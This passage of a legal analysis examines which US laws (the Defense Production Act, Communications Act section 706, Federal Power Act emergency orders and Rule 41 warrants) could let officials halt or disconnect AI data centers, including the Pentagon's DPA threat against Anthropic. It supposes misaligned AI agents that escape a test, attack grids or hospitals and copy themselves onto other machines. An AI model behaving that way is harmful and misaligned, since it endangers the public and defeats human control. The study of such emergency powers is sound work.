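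If allocation can force a company to operate a facility, it seems a small step to let it force the company to stop. The opinion also supports a halt order by stating that the President may use Title I even without an emergency, and that a finding of necessity is probably not reviewable under the APA. Its reading of federal supremacy would also stop a state from using its own law to penalize an operator for shutting down.

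But the office relies heavily on the Act's purpose to reach this result. It argues that Congress's concern for domestic productive capacity would mean little if the President could only redirect existing stock. That argument supports an order to pump oil, but not one that ends production. A court could accept the whole opinion and still refuse to extend it to a halt.

Sable wanted the order, and in the meat case Tyson Foods invoked the Act to defend itself against state claims, so both companies were relying on federal power for protection. The owner of an idled data center would instead be fighting the order. Courts would have to look much harder at what "allocate" permits, and they owe the Justice Department's view no deference.

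### The threat against Anthropic

The government had threatened to use Title I against an AI company a week before the Sable opinion. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth told Amodei that he would invoke the DPA unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

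The threat concerned getting more use out of an AI system rather than halting one, but it prompted the most detailed analysis of what Title I can make an AI developer do. Rozenshtein distinguishes between two demands the Pentagon might have made, one for the same model without the contractual limits on its use and one for Anthropic to retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

The government could argue that, without the contractual limits, it would be buying an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the product and that it sells no version without them. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the Act's application to AI, thought neither argument was a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the government's position was slightly better because the allocation power is so broadly worded.

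Retraining would be harder to justify, because the retrained model would look like a new product. Some federal agencies believe the Act lets them require companies to supply things they do not ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have stated such a power clearly. The regulation on rated orders partly supports him, since 15 CFR 700.13(c) lets a company reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Rozenshtein adds that forced retraining might raise First Amendment questions if choices about how a model behaves are a form of expression.

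In 2023, President Biden used Title VII of the Act to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests. President Trump later revoked that order. Biden's use of the Act makes it harder for a company to argue that it does not cover AI, but a duty to report is far milder than a duty to build or stop something. In an emergency, the same power to demand information could help officials find out who was running what, and where.

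No DPA order against Anthropic is known to have followed the February deadline. The Pentagon instead designated the company a supply-chain risk, so the competing arguments were not tested in court. Bullock expected that a company in Anthropic's position would obey under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order within days. If a data center operator responded to a halt order the same way, its chips would be off while the court considered the request.

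### Making the vendor send a halt command

The distinction between an existing product and a new one also matters for Nvidia. If the company already had a signed firmware file that disabled an H100, the government could direct it to release the file to a named data center. The Act's definition of materials includes technical services "ancillary to the use" of a product, and support for a chip's firmware fits that description well. If Nvidia had no such firmware, Baker's objection would apply in full, because officials would be ordering the company to design, test and sign something that it has publicly said should not exist.

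A rated order would be a weaker tool than a directive for an emergency halt, because Nvidia could reject the order as a request for a service it does not perform. Nvidia would have no equivalent ground for refusing a directive and could only report that it was unable to comply and explain why.

Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts to make Apple unlock iPhones. In those cases, the government relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders to support their own proceedings. The DPA would give the government a stronger legal basis, because in it Congress gave the President a power to compel companies. But a magistrate judge in New York refused one of the FBI's requests, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government the authority it sought. A judge could reach the same conclusion about firmware that disables chips, especially after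 the Supreme Court's tariff ruling.

The government's case would be much stronger if chips used offline licensing, because officials could allocate the licenses and give none to a dangerous site. This resembles how governments allocated aluminum in 1951. The vendor would also only have to withhold a service, not create anything new.

### Penalties

A willful violation of Title I carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. An operator earning $4.8 million a day would earn that much in about three minutes, so the threat of prison and an injunction would matter much more than the fine.

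The President can no longer use the Act to take the chips. Title II originally let him requisition equipment and materials needed for defense, but Congress let that title expire in 1953. Title I governs what the owner does with its property but doesn't give officials the power to take it.

Under section 707 of the Act, a vendor or operator that obeys an order is not liable for damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This would address much of Nvidia's worry about being sued by its customers.

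### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress periodically renews it. Title I lapsed on September 30, 2025, during a dispute over government funding. *Public Law 119-37* (2025), enacted on November 12, ended the lapse. The President could not have issued any orders under Title I during those six weeks.

That law extended the Act only to January 30, 2026. In December 2025, Congress used the annual defense authorization act to move the date to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law then extended the Act again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of August 2, replaced the September date with December 11, 2026. *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, by the trade association ASA, listed the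 DPA among the programs that the bill would continue. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that President Trump signed the bill on September 2, after votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House.

Title I was therefore in force on December 4, 2026, with one week left. The law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported on December 3 that the White House was preparing for another stopgap, lasting until March 31. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* found no agreed plan, partly because some Democrats wanted to restrict money for the war with Iran. A new funding law would renew the DPA only if it also changed the Act's expiry date, as the September law did. Otherwise, a halt order issued on December 10 might have no legal force by the weekend.

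The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections of the act that never expire, including the liability shield and the power to review foreign investment. Neither of these two could support a new order under Title I during a lapse in the act's authorization.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act until September 30, 2031, but would narrow Title I. The President could use Title I only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster declared under federal disaster law, or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026. By mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version, and the bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it.

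The new condition would barely delay a halt order, since a President can declare a national emergency in the same document. Unlike IEEPA, the bill does not require the emergency to have a foreign source. But the bill could change how courts read the Act. If Title I applied only to emergencies, it would look less like a law for managing defense supply, and a judge might more readily accept an order that simply stopped something dangerous.

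### Foreign-owned sites and section 721

Section 721 of the DPA separately allows the President to suspend or prohibit a foreign takeover of an American business if he finds credible evidence that it threatens national security and that other laws, apart from IEEPA, do not give enough protection. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, examines deals for him. If the parties never reported a deal, he can undo it years later.

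The first lawsuit to enforce such an order shows how long the process can take. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice’s First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026), the Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems in 2020 without telling CFIUS. Jupiter makes equipment that organizes video feeds on large displays, and its customers include the US government. CFIUS asked for details in 2024. On July 8, 2025, President Trump gave Suirui 120 days to sell Jupiter. CFIUS later extended the deadline, but Suirui missed it, and the Justice Department sued in February 2026.

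On May 26, 2026, a federal judge put Jupiter under a receiver, an outside manager who answers to the court. A receiver could just as easily run a data center, and one with control of Site B could switch off the chips. But the government needed more than ten months to get from the President's order to the receivership. It won partly because both sides agreed that courts could not review the President's security findings. The judge let the companies argue that the process had been unfair, but decided that CFIUS had told them enough.

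Section 721 is more useful before an emergency. CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal to reduce a security risk, so it could allow a foreign company to buy a data center only if an approved American manager could shut it down on the government's instruction. Officials could then enforce that condition in an emergency, as they could a shutdown clause in an export license. Section 721 would not help with a foreign customer that only rents computing time, because an ordinary rental gives the customer no control over an American business.

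### The DPA at the three sites

| | Rated order | Directive to the operator | Directive to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | Possible for rented chips, weak if the company trains its own models | Arguable, untested | Arguable for existing firmware, doubtful for new firmware |
| Site B, foreign owner | Same as Site A | Same as Site A, with section 721 as a slow alternative | Same as Site A |
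| Site B, foreign renter | Can displace the renter | Arguable, and easier if it diverts the chips | Same as Site A |
| Site C | No practical power over the owner | None | Arguable for existing firmware, but the owner must install it |

At Site A, the best order would require the American operator to end a named job and either hold the machines for defense work or keep them off until a stated date. The order would bind the company on delivery, and the company already has the means to obey. The owner would mainly argue that the Act concerns supply. This objection is serious, but it is easier to overcome than the complete lack of a foreign interest, which officials would face under IEEPA.

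Foreign ownership changes little at Site B, because Title I applies to companies operating in the United States regardless of who owns them. But a foreign renter is easier to deal with. If the danger comes from its work, the government can give its computing time to another customer, and the American owner may not object if it still gets paid.

Title I gives the President no practical way to command the Malaysian company that runs Site C. He could direct Nvidia, whose engineers would perform the service in California, but someone in Malaysia would still have to load the firmware.

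## Emergency powers over wire and radio in the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the President close a facility and have its equipment removed. IEEPA, export control law and Title I of the DPA contain no power this direct. But the section covers facilities for communication, and AI chips mainly compute. After the required proclamation, the President could probably use the section to cut a data center off from the internet, but would have much more trouble using it to stop the chips inside.

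### What the section provides

Section 706 of the Communications Act is codified at 47 U.S.C. § 606, under the heading "War powers of President". Its first four subsections grant the powers. A different section 706, in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, concerns the spread of broadband.

| | When the President can act | What he can do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | During a war in which the United States is engaged | Make carriers give priority to essential communications |
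| (b) | During such a war | Use the armed forces to stop people obstructing communications by force or threats |
| (c) | After proclaiming war, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency, or to preserve neutrality | Suspend or amend rules for radio stations and emitting devices; close stations and some devices; remove their equipment; let a department use or control them |
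| (d) | After proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States | Do the same for any "facility or station for wire communication" |

Subsections (c) and (d) also require the President to deem the action necessary for national security or defense. Neither requires a foreign owner, a hearing or a waiting period. The rules he can suspend are those of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and interstate telephone service. Subsection (g) bars him from making any change to them that the FCC could not lawfully make.

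Subsection (c) sets no end date for a closing. Powers under (d), and any orders still in effect under them, end six months after the war or threat does. Subsection (d) also lets Congress set an earlier date by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President. That provision is probably void, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot take binding action of this kind without giving the President a chance to veto it.

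Someone who willfully disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $1,000, a year in prison, or both. A company faces a fine of up to $5,000, half the maximum under the DPA. The limits rise to $20,000 and 20 years for anyone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The power to remove equipment would matter more than these fines. If an operator refused to comply, officials acting under the other statutes would need separate authority to enter and take the machines. Section 706 arguably provides that authority for communications equipment.

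Only the President can issue the proclamation. A 2012 executive order then lets the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy exercise most of the powers, including the power to close facilities. The President could sign the proclamation and the Director could sign an order under it on the same day.

### The proclamation

A large data center normally connects to the internet through fiber-optic cable, which falls under subsection (d). It may also keep a satellite or microwave link as a backup, which falls under subsection (c). In an AI emergency with no threat of war, the President could therefore close the backup radio link but not the fiber connection.

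The wire power has a narrower trigger than the radio power because it is newer. According to notes in the U.S. Code, the radio language comes from the Radio Act of 1912, which licensed every station on the condition that it could be closed in "time of war, public peril or disaster". Congress added the wire power in January 1942 as a war measure.

A foreign government's cyberattack could support a proclamation that a threat of war exists, but an attack by a misaligned American AI system operating from Virginia could not, unless officials mistook it for a foreign attack. They might have made that mistake during the first four days of the Hugging Face intrusion.

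The President could proclaim a state of war based on the fighting with Iran since February 2026, but the fighting alone does not activate the wire power in section 706(d). Neither does the Iran emergency declared under IEEPA in 1979, because that power requires more than a national emergency. The official notes to section 706, in a U.S. Code copy from March 2026, list several wartime orders that presidents later revoked and none still in force. Such notes lag behind events, so they do not rule out a proclamation issued since the fighting began.

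Measures under IEEPA must deal with the declared threat, but subsection (d) has no such wording. It requires only that the President deem the closing necessary for national security and defense while the war or threat lasts. Officials might therefore try to use a proclamation about Iran against a data center that had nothing to do with Iran. A court might still require some connection to the war, given the section's heading and history.

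### Emitting devices

Subsection (c) lets the President close devices that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilocycles and 100,000 megacycles (10 kilohertz to 100 gigahertz). Every working processor emits some electromagnetic radiation, and an H100's clock runs at just under 2 gigahertz, well inside that range.

But the device must also be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added this language in October 1951, during the Korean War, because an enemy might navigate by such equipment. A bomber crew, for example, could steer toward a strong radio transmitter. The emissions of a server inside a metal cabinet are too faint to navigate by, so the closing power does not cover AI chips.

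The power to suspend or amend FCC rules is broader, because it applies to all emitting devices, whether or not they help with navigation. The FCC's interference rules cover computers and require operators to switch off a device when the agency notifies them that it is causing harmful interference. A President might try to amend those rules to ban a dangerous cluster, but subsection (g) would probably prevent this, since the FCC makes the rules to prevent radio interference and could not use them to ban a computer for what it was calculating.

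### Whether a cluster is a wire facility

The government's best argument that the Communications Act's emergency powers cover AI chips rests on the U.S. Code's definition of wire communication. The definition covers the transmission of "signals" of all kinds by wire, cable or a similar connection, along with all facilities and apparatus "incidental to such transmission". The thousands of chips in a cluster constantly send one another signals over copper and fiber, and on a literal reading those signals are wire communication.

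The operator would not be exempt simply because it is not a telephone company. In *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), its report on the 1942 amendment, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce noted that companies in other businesses owned thousands of miles of wire, and it gave the number of such companies as one reason the President needed the power. A private network between a cloud company's buildings looks like a modern version of that wire.

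The chips themselves are harder to fit under subsection (d), which covers a facility "for" wire communication. The definition of wire communication covers equipment that serves the transmission of signals, but the signals sent between racks in a cluster serve the computation. Elsewhere, the Communications Act treats transmission and processing separately. It defines "telecommunications" as sending information without changing its form or content, and an "information service" as offering a capability for "generating", "transforming" or "processing" information by way of telecommunications. An AI model rented out over the internet closely matches the second definition. Neither term appears in (d), but they show that Congress knew how to describe processing when it meant to.

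The government could make a better argument for closing only the network that joins the servers, because its cables and switches exist to carry signals. Closing it would stop a large training run, since chips training the same model must exchange results every few seconds. Individual servers could still operate. A typical H100 server has eight GPUs with their own internal connections, enough to run many large models without the rest of the cluster.

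The operator could also object that its network lies entirely within one building. The Act generally applies to interstate and foreign communication, and another provision in the U.S. Code excludes carriers' in-state communication service. The government would reply that subsection (d) covers "any or all" wire facilities within American jurisdiction, and that a cluster answering users in other states is part of an interstate system. No court is known to have decided the question.

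The literal reading is also too broad. If a computer counted as a wire facility because signals pass through its cables, a President who proclaimed a threat of war could close every office, factory and home that has a computer. After the tariff ruling, the government would need clearer statutory language to claim a power this broad.

### Internet service after *Loper Bright*

The fiber that connects a data center to the outside world is much easier to classify, because on any ordinary reading it is a facility for wire communication. The power to close it does not depend on whether its owner is a common carrier, a company that must serve the public on regulated terms.

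The priority power in (a) applies only to carriers, and carrier status also affects which FCC rules the President could rewrite. The FCC made internet providers common carriers in 2015 on a party-line vote, as the Federalist Society recounts. It reversed itself in 2017 and tried to make them carriers again in 2024.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In January 2025, a federal appeals court applied that decision, held that broadband internet access is an information service, and struck down the FCC's newest rules. The case concerned ordinary retail service, but large data centers often lease dedicated lines, and some of their suppliers may still be carriers.

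*Loper Bright* would also matter if the FCC announced that an AI cluster was a wire facility. Before that 2024 decision, a court might have accepted the agency's reading of the statute if it was plausible. A court would now interpret the statute for itself, though it might still defer to the President's judgment that a threat of war existed.

Opderbeck warned in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* that supporters of net neutrality (rules against internet providers favoring or blocking traffic) might be accidentally strengthening emergency powers. If the FCC can regulate the internet, the President may have more rules to suspend in a crisis. The 2025 ruling reduces that risk but leaves in place the separate power to close facilities.

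Matthew Conaty, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, is more concerned about the priority power. He worries that a President could use it to slow particular social networks or news sites, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications*. Officials could slow a data center's traffic in the same way, by giving all other traffic priority. This would annoy the data center's users but would not reliably contain a dangerous system.

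### What keeps running after the links are cut

Closing the links would shut out remote users but leave the chips on. A training run whose data is on site could continue for weeks, saving its progress to local storage. A run spread over several data centers would probably stall once the centers could no longer exchange results.

Disconnection works best against a system that is attacking other computers. AI agents inside the site would lose contact with their targets and with any copies of themselves elsewhere. They could still act on anything connected to the site's internal network, and the copies elsewhere would keep operating. Officials would first have to trace the attack to the right site.

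The order would have to cover every network connection to the data center. Large data centers usually buy connections from several carriers, so shutting off one carrier's connection would just shift the traffic to another. Disconnecting the whole site would also cut off unrelated customers, which could include hospitals and banks.

Engineers who manage the machines remotely would lose access too. Staff in the building could still shut the machines down by hand, but section 706 would not clearly require them to. Unless the chips used offline licensing and ran out of licenses, officials would need another legal basis to ban their use or cut off their electricity.

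### The wartime takeovers

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, President Wilson closed private radio stations or put them under Navy control. According to the Consumer Technology Association's *The Day Radio Died*, the order seemed sensible at the time partly because a German-owned station on Long Island had been caught in 1915 sending coded messages to submarines.

Wilson needed a new law to take over the telephone and telegraph systems. Congress passed it on July 16, 1918, allowing him to control them for the rest of the war. Six days later he placed them under Postmaster General Albert Burleson from the end of the month. In his proclamation, reprinted in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce report, Wilson told the companies' managers and employees to keep running the systems as usual. The law authorized him to supervise, possess and operate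 the systems but did not mention closing them.

After Pearl Harbor, Congress added the power to close wire facilities. President Roosevelt had already used the radio power on December 10, 1941, when he gave a board of military and civilian officials control over stations. Eight days later, the House committee recommended extending these powers to wire because the military might need to close or use a facility "without any delay whatsoever". The committee also said that no agency planned to take over communications in general and that the President would act "in particular instances".

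This history helps the government justify an emergency order against a single site's connections, including a private company's own cables, but it gives much less support for an order to stop computing. The committee was concerned with messages and their routes, and it wanted to control wire because a message blocked on the radio could go by cable instead. Truman revoked Roosevelt's orders in February 1947, and that July Congress declared the war over for the purposes of the section.

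### The 2010 argument over a kill switch

Section 706 drew public attention again when senators proposed new emergency powers over computer networks. Senator Jay Rockefeller's Cybersecurity Act of 2009 contained what critics called an internet "kill switch". According to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Internet Kill Switch Legislation* (2011), sponsors replaced it with a duty to prepare response plans with industry and added that the bill did not expand the President's existing authority.

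In June 2010 Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced a separate bill, S. 3480, that would have let the President impose emergency measures on critical infrastructure. When critics said the bill would create a kill switch, Lieberman replied that the President already had one. In remarks published by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which he chaired, he said section 706 "arguably" allowed a President to shut down much of the country's communications during an actual or impending attack. He said his bill would give the President a "scalpel" to use instead of that "sledgehammer". *Myth v Reality* (2011), a fact sheet defending the bill, described the existing power as "nearly unchecked authority".

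The bill's sponsors had a reason to describe section 706 as broadly as possible, because that made their own bill look modest. The trade association CCIA pointed out that the bill left section 706 unchanged, so a President would have had both the bill's narrower powers and the broader ones in section 706. Courts also give little weight to what one Congress thinks an earlier Congress meant.

In its December 2010 report, quoted by Opderbeck, the committee accepted that the President could "shut a network down". But it was not sure that he could order something smaller, such as blocking one malicious pattern of traffic, or direct a company outside the communications sector, such as a power plant, to protect its own networks. An AI data center would raise the same doubt as the power plant.

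An early Justice Department opinion on the radio power was more permissive about smaller measures, concluding that a President who could take over a station could instead stop it from sending particular messages abroad. By the same reasoning, an order could block one customer's traffic and leave the rest of a data center connected. But the power would still cover only messages, so it would not extend to a chip that sends none.

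Congress passed neither bill, so the gap that the committee identified remained.

### Standard Operating Procedure 303

The government already has a procedure for shutting down communications quickly, but it covers only wireless networks. The National Communications System, a federal body that planned for emergencies, approved the procedure, called Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), in March 2006. *Memorandum Opinion*, a later court ruling by Boasberg on SOP 303, lists preventing the remote detonation of a bomb as one of its purposes.

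According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, state homeland security advisers or officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decide whether to shut down service. The National Coordinating Center asks them a set series of questions and manages the process with the carriers. Under the redacted text of the center's *SOP 303* (2009), an official who phones in a request about service at a site or in a region has an hour to confirm it in writing.

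A case summary by Midpage (2015) describes these shutdowns as voluntary. The procedure therefore lets officials ask carriers for help but gives them no new power to compel it. Local officials may not need the procedure. In August 2011, San Francisco's BART transit agency cut cellular service in four stations for three hours to disrupt a planned protest.

EPIC requested the document in 2012 and sued DHS the next year. The district court ordered its release in November 2013, but the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *EPIC v. DHS* on February 10, 2015, holding that DHS could withhold much of the text because publishing it might endanger lives. DHS had argued that criminals could use the details to impersonate officials and get past the checks on callers. DHS released a less heavily redacted version that July, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016.

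The case concerned public records, so the courts did not rule on whether the government can lawfully shut down a network. SOP 303 is more useful as a model for emergency preparation. A similar arrangement with data-center operators could settle in advance whom to call and how to prove that a request is genuine, which would save time even if operators were free to refuse. It would also have to prevent impostors from persuading operators to shut down sites that are running normally.

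### Attempts to narrow the section

In September 2020, Senator Rand Paul and a bipartisan group of colleagues proposed a bill to amend the section (Gigafact, *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies*). Representative Anna Eshoo's bill would have kept the power but allowed the President to use it only against an imminent and specific threat to life or national security, and only by the least restrictive means (Office of Rep. Eshoo, *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*).

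The president would have to notify congressional leaders within 12 hours or the order would lapse. It would also lapse 48 hours after the notice unless three-fifths of each chamber approved it, including at least a quarter of the minority party's members. Congressional leaders could agree to extend the 48 hours. Under those rules, officials who cut off a dangerous data center on a Friday night might have to reconnect it by Monday morning.

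Eshoo's office thought that no one could shut down the whole internet, because it has no central point of control, but that current law could let a President order internet providers to stop operating indefinitely. Neither bill became law, and the official notes of March 2026 list no amendment since 1951. Conaty said in GBH's *How a century old law could be used to assert presidential* (2025) that he knew of no current effort to reform the section.

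### Section 706 at the three sites

These ratings assume that the President has proclaimed a state or threat of war.

| | Close the internet links | Close the internal network | Stop the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | Strong | Arguable | Weak |
| Site B | Strong | Arguable | Weak |
| Site C | Only at the American end | None | None |

Section 706 does not require a foreign interest in the property, the requirement that rules out IEEPA at Site A. It also has no equivalent of the Berman Amendment, so a company could not defeat an order just by showing that the order restricted information, though the company could still raise the First Amendment. The order could go to the carriers as well as the operator, which would help if the operator refused to cooperate.

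At Site B, the customer's location matters but ownership does not. A renter that controls its jobs from abroad would lose contact with them as soon as the links closed. The jobs would keep running until they finished or the American operator ended them, which it could do under its own contract.

Subsection (d) covers only facilities within American jurisdiction, so the President could not close Site C or its local connections. He could close an undersea cable where it comes ashore in the United States, since the 1941 committee specifically included cables. That would disrupt many other users to isolate one building in Malaysia, whose traffic could still travel through Singapore. Telling American carriers to block only Site C's traffic would be more sensible, but the Senate committee was not sure the section allows smaller measures of this kind.

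## Routes outside the four main statutes

Cutting off all of a data center's electricity would stop its chips, while closing its internet links under Section 706 would leave them running. Two sections of the Federal Power Act let the Secretary of Energy issue emergency orders about electricity, but Congress wrote both to protect the grid. When officials used one of them on data centers in 2026, they wanted the sites to run their own generators, not to shut down.

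### Emergency orders over electricity

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act dates from 1935. During a war or an emergency, it lets the Secretary of Energy require whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" he thinks will best meet the emergency, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* explains. The emergency can arise from a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or power plants, "or other causes". The Secretary can act without a presidential declaration, and an order can be binding as soon as he signs it.

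To halt Site A, an official could argue that an order about delivery can reduce one customer's delivery to zero, and that "other causes" include a dangerous AI system. Past orders offer little support for this argument. From 2000 to October 1, 2026, the Energy Department issued emergency orders for 39 events, 23 of them storms, heat waves or other weather. Every order up to 2024 either kept power plants running or connected the Texas grid to neighboring grids. The Congressional Research Service found no published order that required a generator to reduce its output.

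A recent ruling weakens the argument further. In May 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered J.H. Campbell, a Michigan coal plant, to stay open just before its planned retirement. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the order on September 11, 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard called section 202(c) "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop", according to CBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping west Michigan coal plant open* (2026). The judges wrote that intervention might have been appropriate if the department had identified a concrete supply problem likely to black out a particular area, according to a passage quoted in FOX 2 Detroit's *Court strikes down Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open*.

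An AI system attacking hospitals is not a supply problem. Officials would also struggle to use an electricity shortage as a pretext for halting Site A's chips, because the chips draw only 70 megawatts. That is about 0.04% of the peak demand that PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, forecast for July 2, 2026.

### The 2026 orders on backup generators

Energy Secretary Chris Wright had complained that 35 gigawatts of backup generators were "just sitting there", according to E&E News' *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*. In January 2026 he told grid operators that he would order their use in emergencies. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) dates the first order to January 24. It covered data centers and other large customers of ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. Six other grid operators received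 similar orders that winter, and the department issued seven more in the summer.

The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), issued on May 18, let PJM direct data centers to run their backup generators as a last resort before it cut off other customers. PJM had asked for this so that data centers would use their own power instead of the grid's. The order exempted generators that serve critical needs, such as those at hospitals and military sites, and expired two days later. On July 2, conditions "nearly compelled" PJM to use a later order, according to the department's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026). The Congressional Research Service could not establish how much anyone has used backup generators under these orders.

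The orders apply to customer-owned generators, so the department evidently believes that section 202(c) lets it command a data center directly as well as through a utility. That would help the government at Site A if a court agreed. But a data center that obeys one of these orders leaves the grid and keeps computing on its own generators. To stop the chips, the Secretary would have to both order the utility to cut the power and forbid the operator to start its generators. Some AI data centers run mainly on gas turbines, so cutting their grid connection might have no effect.

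### Attacks on the grid

Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, comes closer to a halt power. The President must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. This means a physical attack, a solar storm or a "malicious act using electronic communication" that is significantly harming the reliability of critical parts of the grid, or is about to. The Secretary can then order any emergency measures he considers necessary to protect or restore that reliability, "with or without notice, hearing, or report".

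A grid security emergency order can apply to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical parts of the high-voltage system. It lasts up to 15 days, and each renewal requires a new written determination from the President. The Department of Energy (2018) has had procedures for these orders since January 2018, but no President is known to have declared a grid security emergency.

If an AI system at Site A were breaking into the grid's control systems, the Secretary could arguably order the operator to stop the system's computing because doing so would protect the grid. The operator might reply that an act is malicious only if a person means harm, so the section does not cover a system acting against its owner's wishes. Early in an attack, the government could answer that it had not yet ruled out a human attacker. The operator might also deny being a "user" of the high-voltage system if it bought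 power through local distribution lines, though a site as large as Site A may well connect to it directly.

Site A could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day, before adjustment for inflation, for disobeying the order. That is about a fifth of what it could earn each day by renting out its chips. The section would not apply if the same system attacked only banks, or if it had only behaved alarmingly in training.

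### Texas and its large customers

State legislatures can regulate a data center under their general power to protect public safety, without a foreign threat or a defense purpose. Part of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), for example, covers new or expanded sites that would draw more than 75 megawatts, a threshold that the state's utility commission can lower. A site like Site A would probably exceed it once cooling and other equipment are counted. When electricity runs short and ERCOT has used nearly all its other options, ERCOT can have the utility make such a customer either run its backup generators or reduce its demand. A customer with enough generators can therefore keep its chips running.

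Another part of the law covers customers that connect to the high-voltage grid after December 31, 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural gas sites. Before these customers connect, their utilities must arrange for any equipment needed to curtail them during a "firm load shed", when utilities cut off customers to prevent the grid from collapsing. Utility Dive contrasts this mandatory curtailment with the law's voluntary program, under which large customers can offer to reduce their demand.

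Texas utilities may end up with the equipment to disconnect new data centers quickly, but the law does not let them use it to shut down a dangerous AI system when the grid is operating normally. The Texas Legislature could add a dangerous AI system as a second ground for disconnection. It would also have to stop data centers from switching to their own generators.

### Warrants for infected machines

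The FBI has already sent commands to thousands of privately owned computers, using warrants under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. A magistrate judge can ordinarily authorize a search only within the judge's own district. Since 2016, a judge has also been able to authorize remote access to computers in other districts if someone has used technical means to hide where the computers are, or if hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts.

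In December 2023, a federal court in Texas issued warrants for hundreds of American home and small-office routers. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, had infected them with malware called KV Botnet to conceal its attacks on critical infrastructure. The FBI relied on the five-district provision and sent commands that deleted the malware and blocked contact with the botnet's other hijacked devices. The block lasted only until the owner restarted the router. The government announced the operation in January 2024. That same month, a separate operation neutralized a network of hundreds of routers controlled by Russian military intelligence, according to the Justice Department.

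The PlugX operation was larger and took longer. Mustang Panda, another group backed by China, had used PlugX malware to control and steal information from Windows computers. The French security company Sekoia found the group's control server in September 2023, and French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024, Courthouse News reported. The malware contained a command to delete itself, which the FBI tested to confirm that it did not affect the computers' legitimate functions. A federal court in Pennsylvania then issued nine warrants, the first in August 2024. By the time the last one expired on January 3, 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, according to the Justice Department.

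The owners in both cases were victims. The FBI removed software they had not chosen to install, and their machines kept working. The operator of Site A, by contrast, chose its software and wants to run it. Training a model is not in itself a crime, so a judge would have no basis for a warrant. The FBI also could not install its own firmware on the chips, because they accept only firmware signed by Nvidia. Officials would need another authority, perhaps the All Writs Act, to make Nvidia help.

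The warrants would be more useful against an AI system that had copied itself onto other people's computers. If it had broken into machines in five districts, a judge could probably authorize the FBI to delete the copies, much as the FBI deleted PlugX. But the FBI would need a way to find the copies and send them commands. For PlugX, ten months passed between Sekoia's discovery of the server and the French takeover.

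An ordinary search warrant could also help if an AI system at Site A were attacking other computers. Rule 41 lets a judge authorize the seizure of property used in a crime, by telephone if the request is urgent. FBI agents could then enter the building and disconnect the servers. Officials acting under most of the other laws would need separate authority to do that.

The government would have difficulty showing that somebody had committed a crime. Federal computer-crime law generally requires a person to act knowingly or intentionally, and a company whose AI agents escape from a test has not meant to break into anything. The government's case would be stronger if the company learned of the attack and let it continue. Even then, a judge might hesitate to let investigators seize 100,000 chips mainly to prevent future harm, since they could copy the evidence they needed from far fewer machines.

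None of these warrants would authorize American agents to enter Site C. French authorities led the international PlugX operation, and the FBI's warrants covered only computers in the United States. A similar operation at Site C would depend on Malaysian officials.

### Directives to federal agencies

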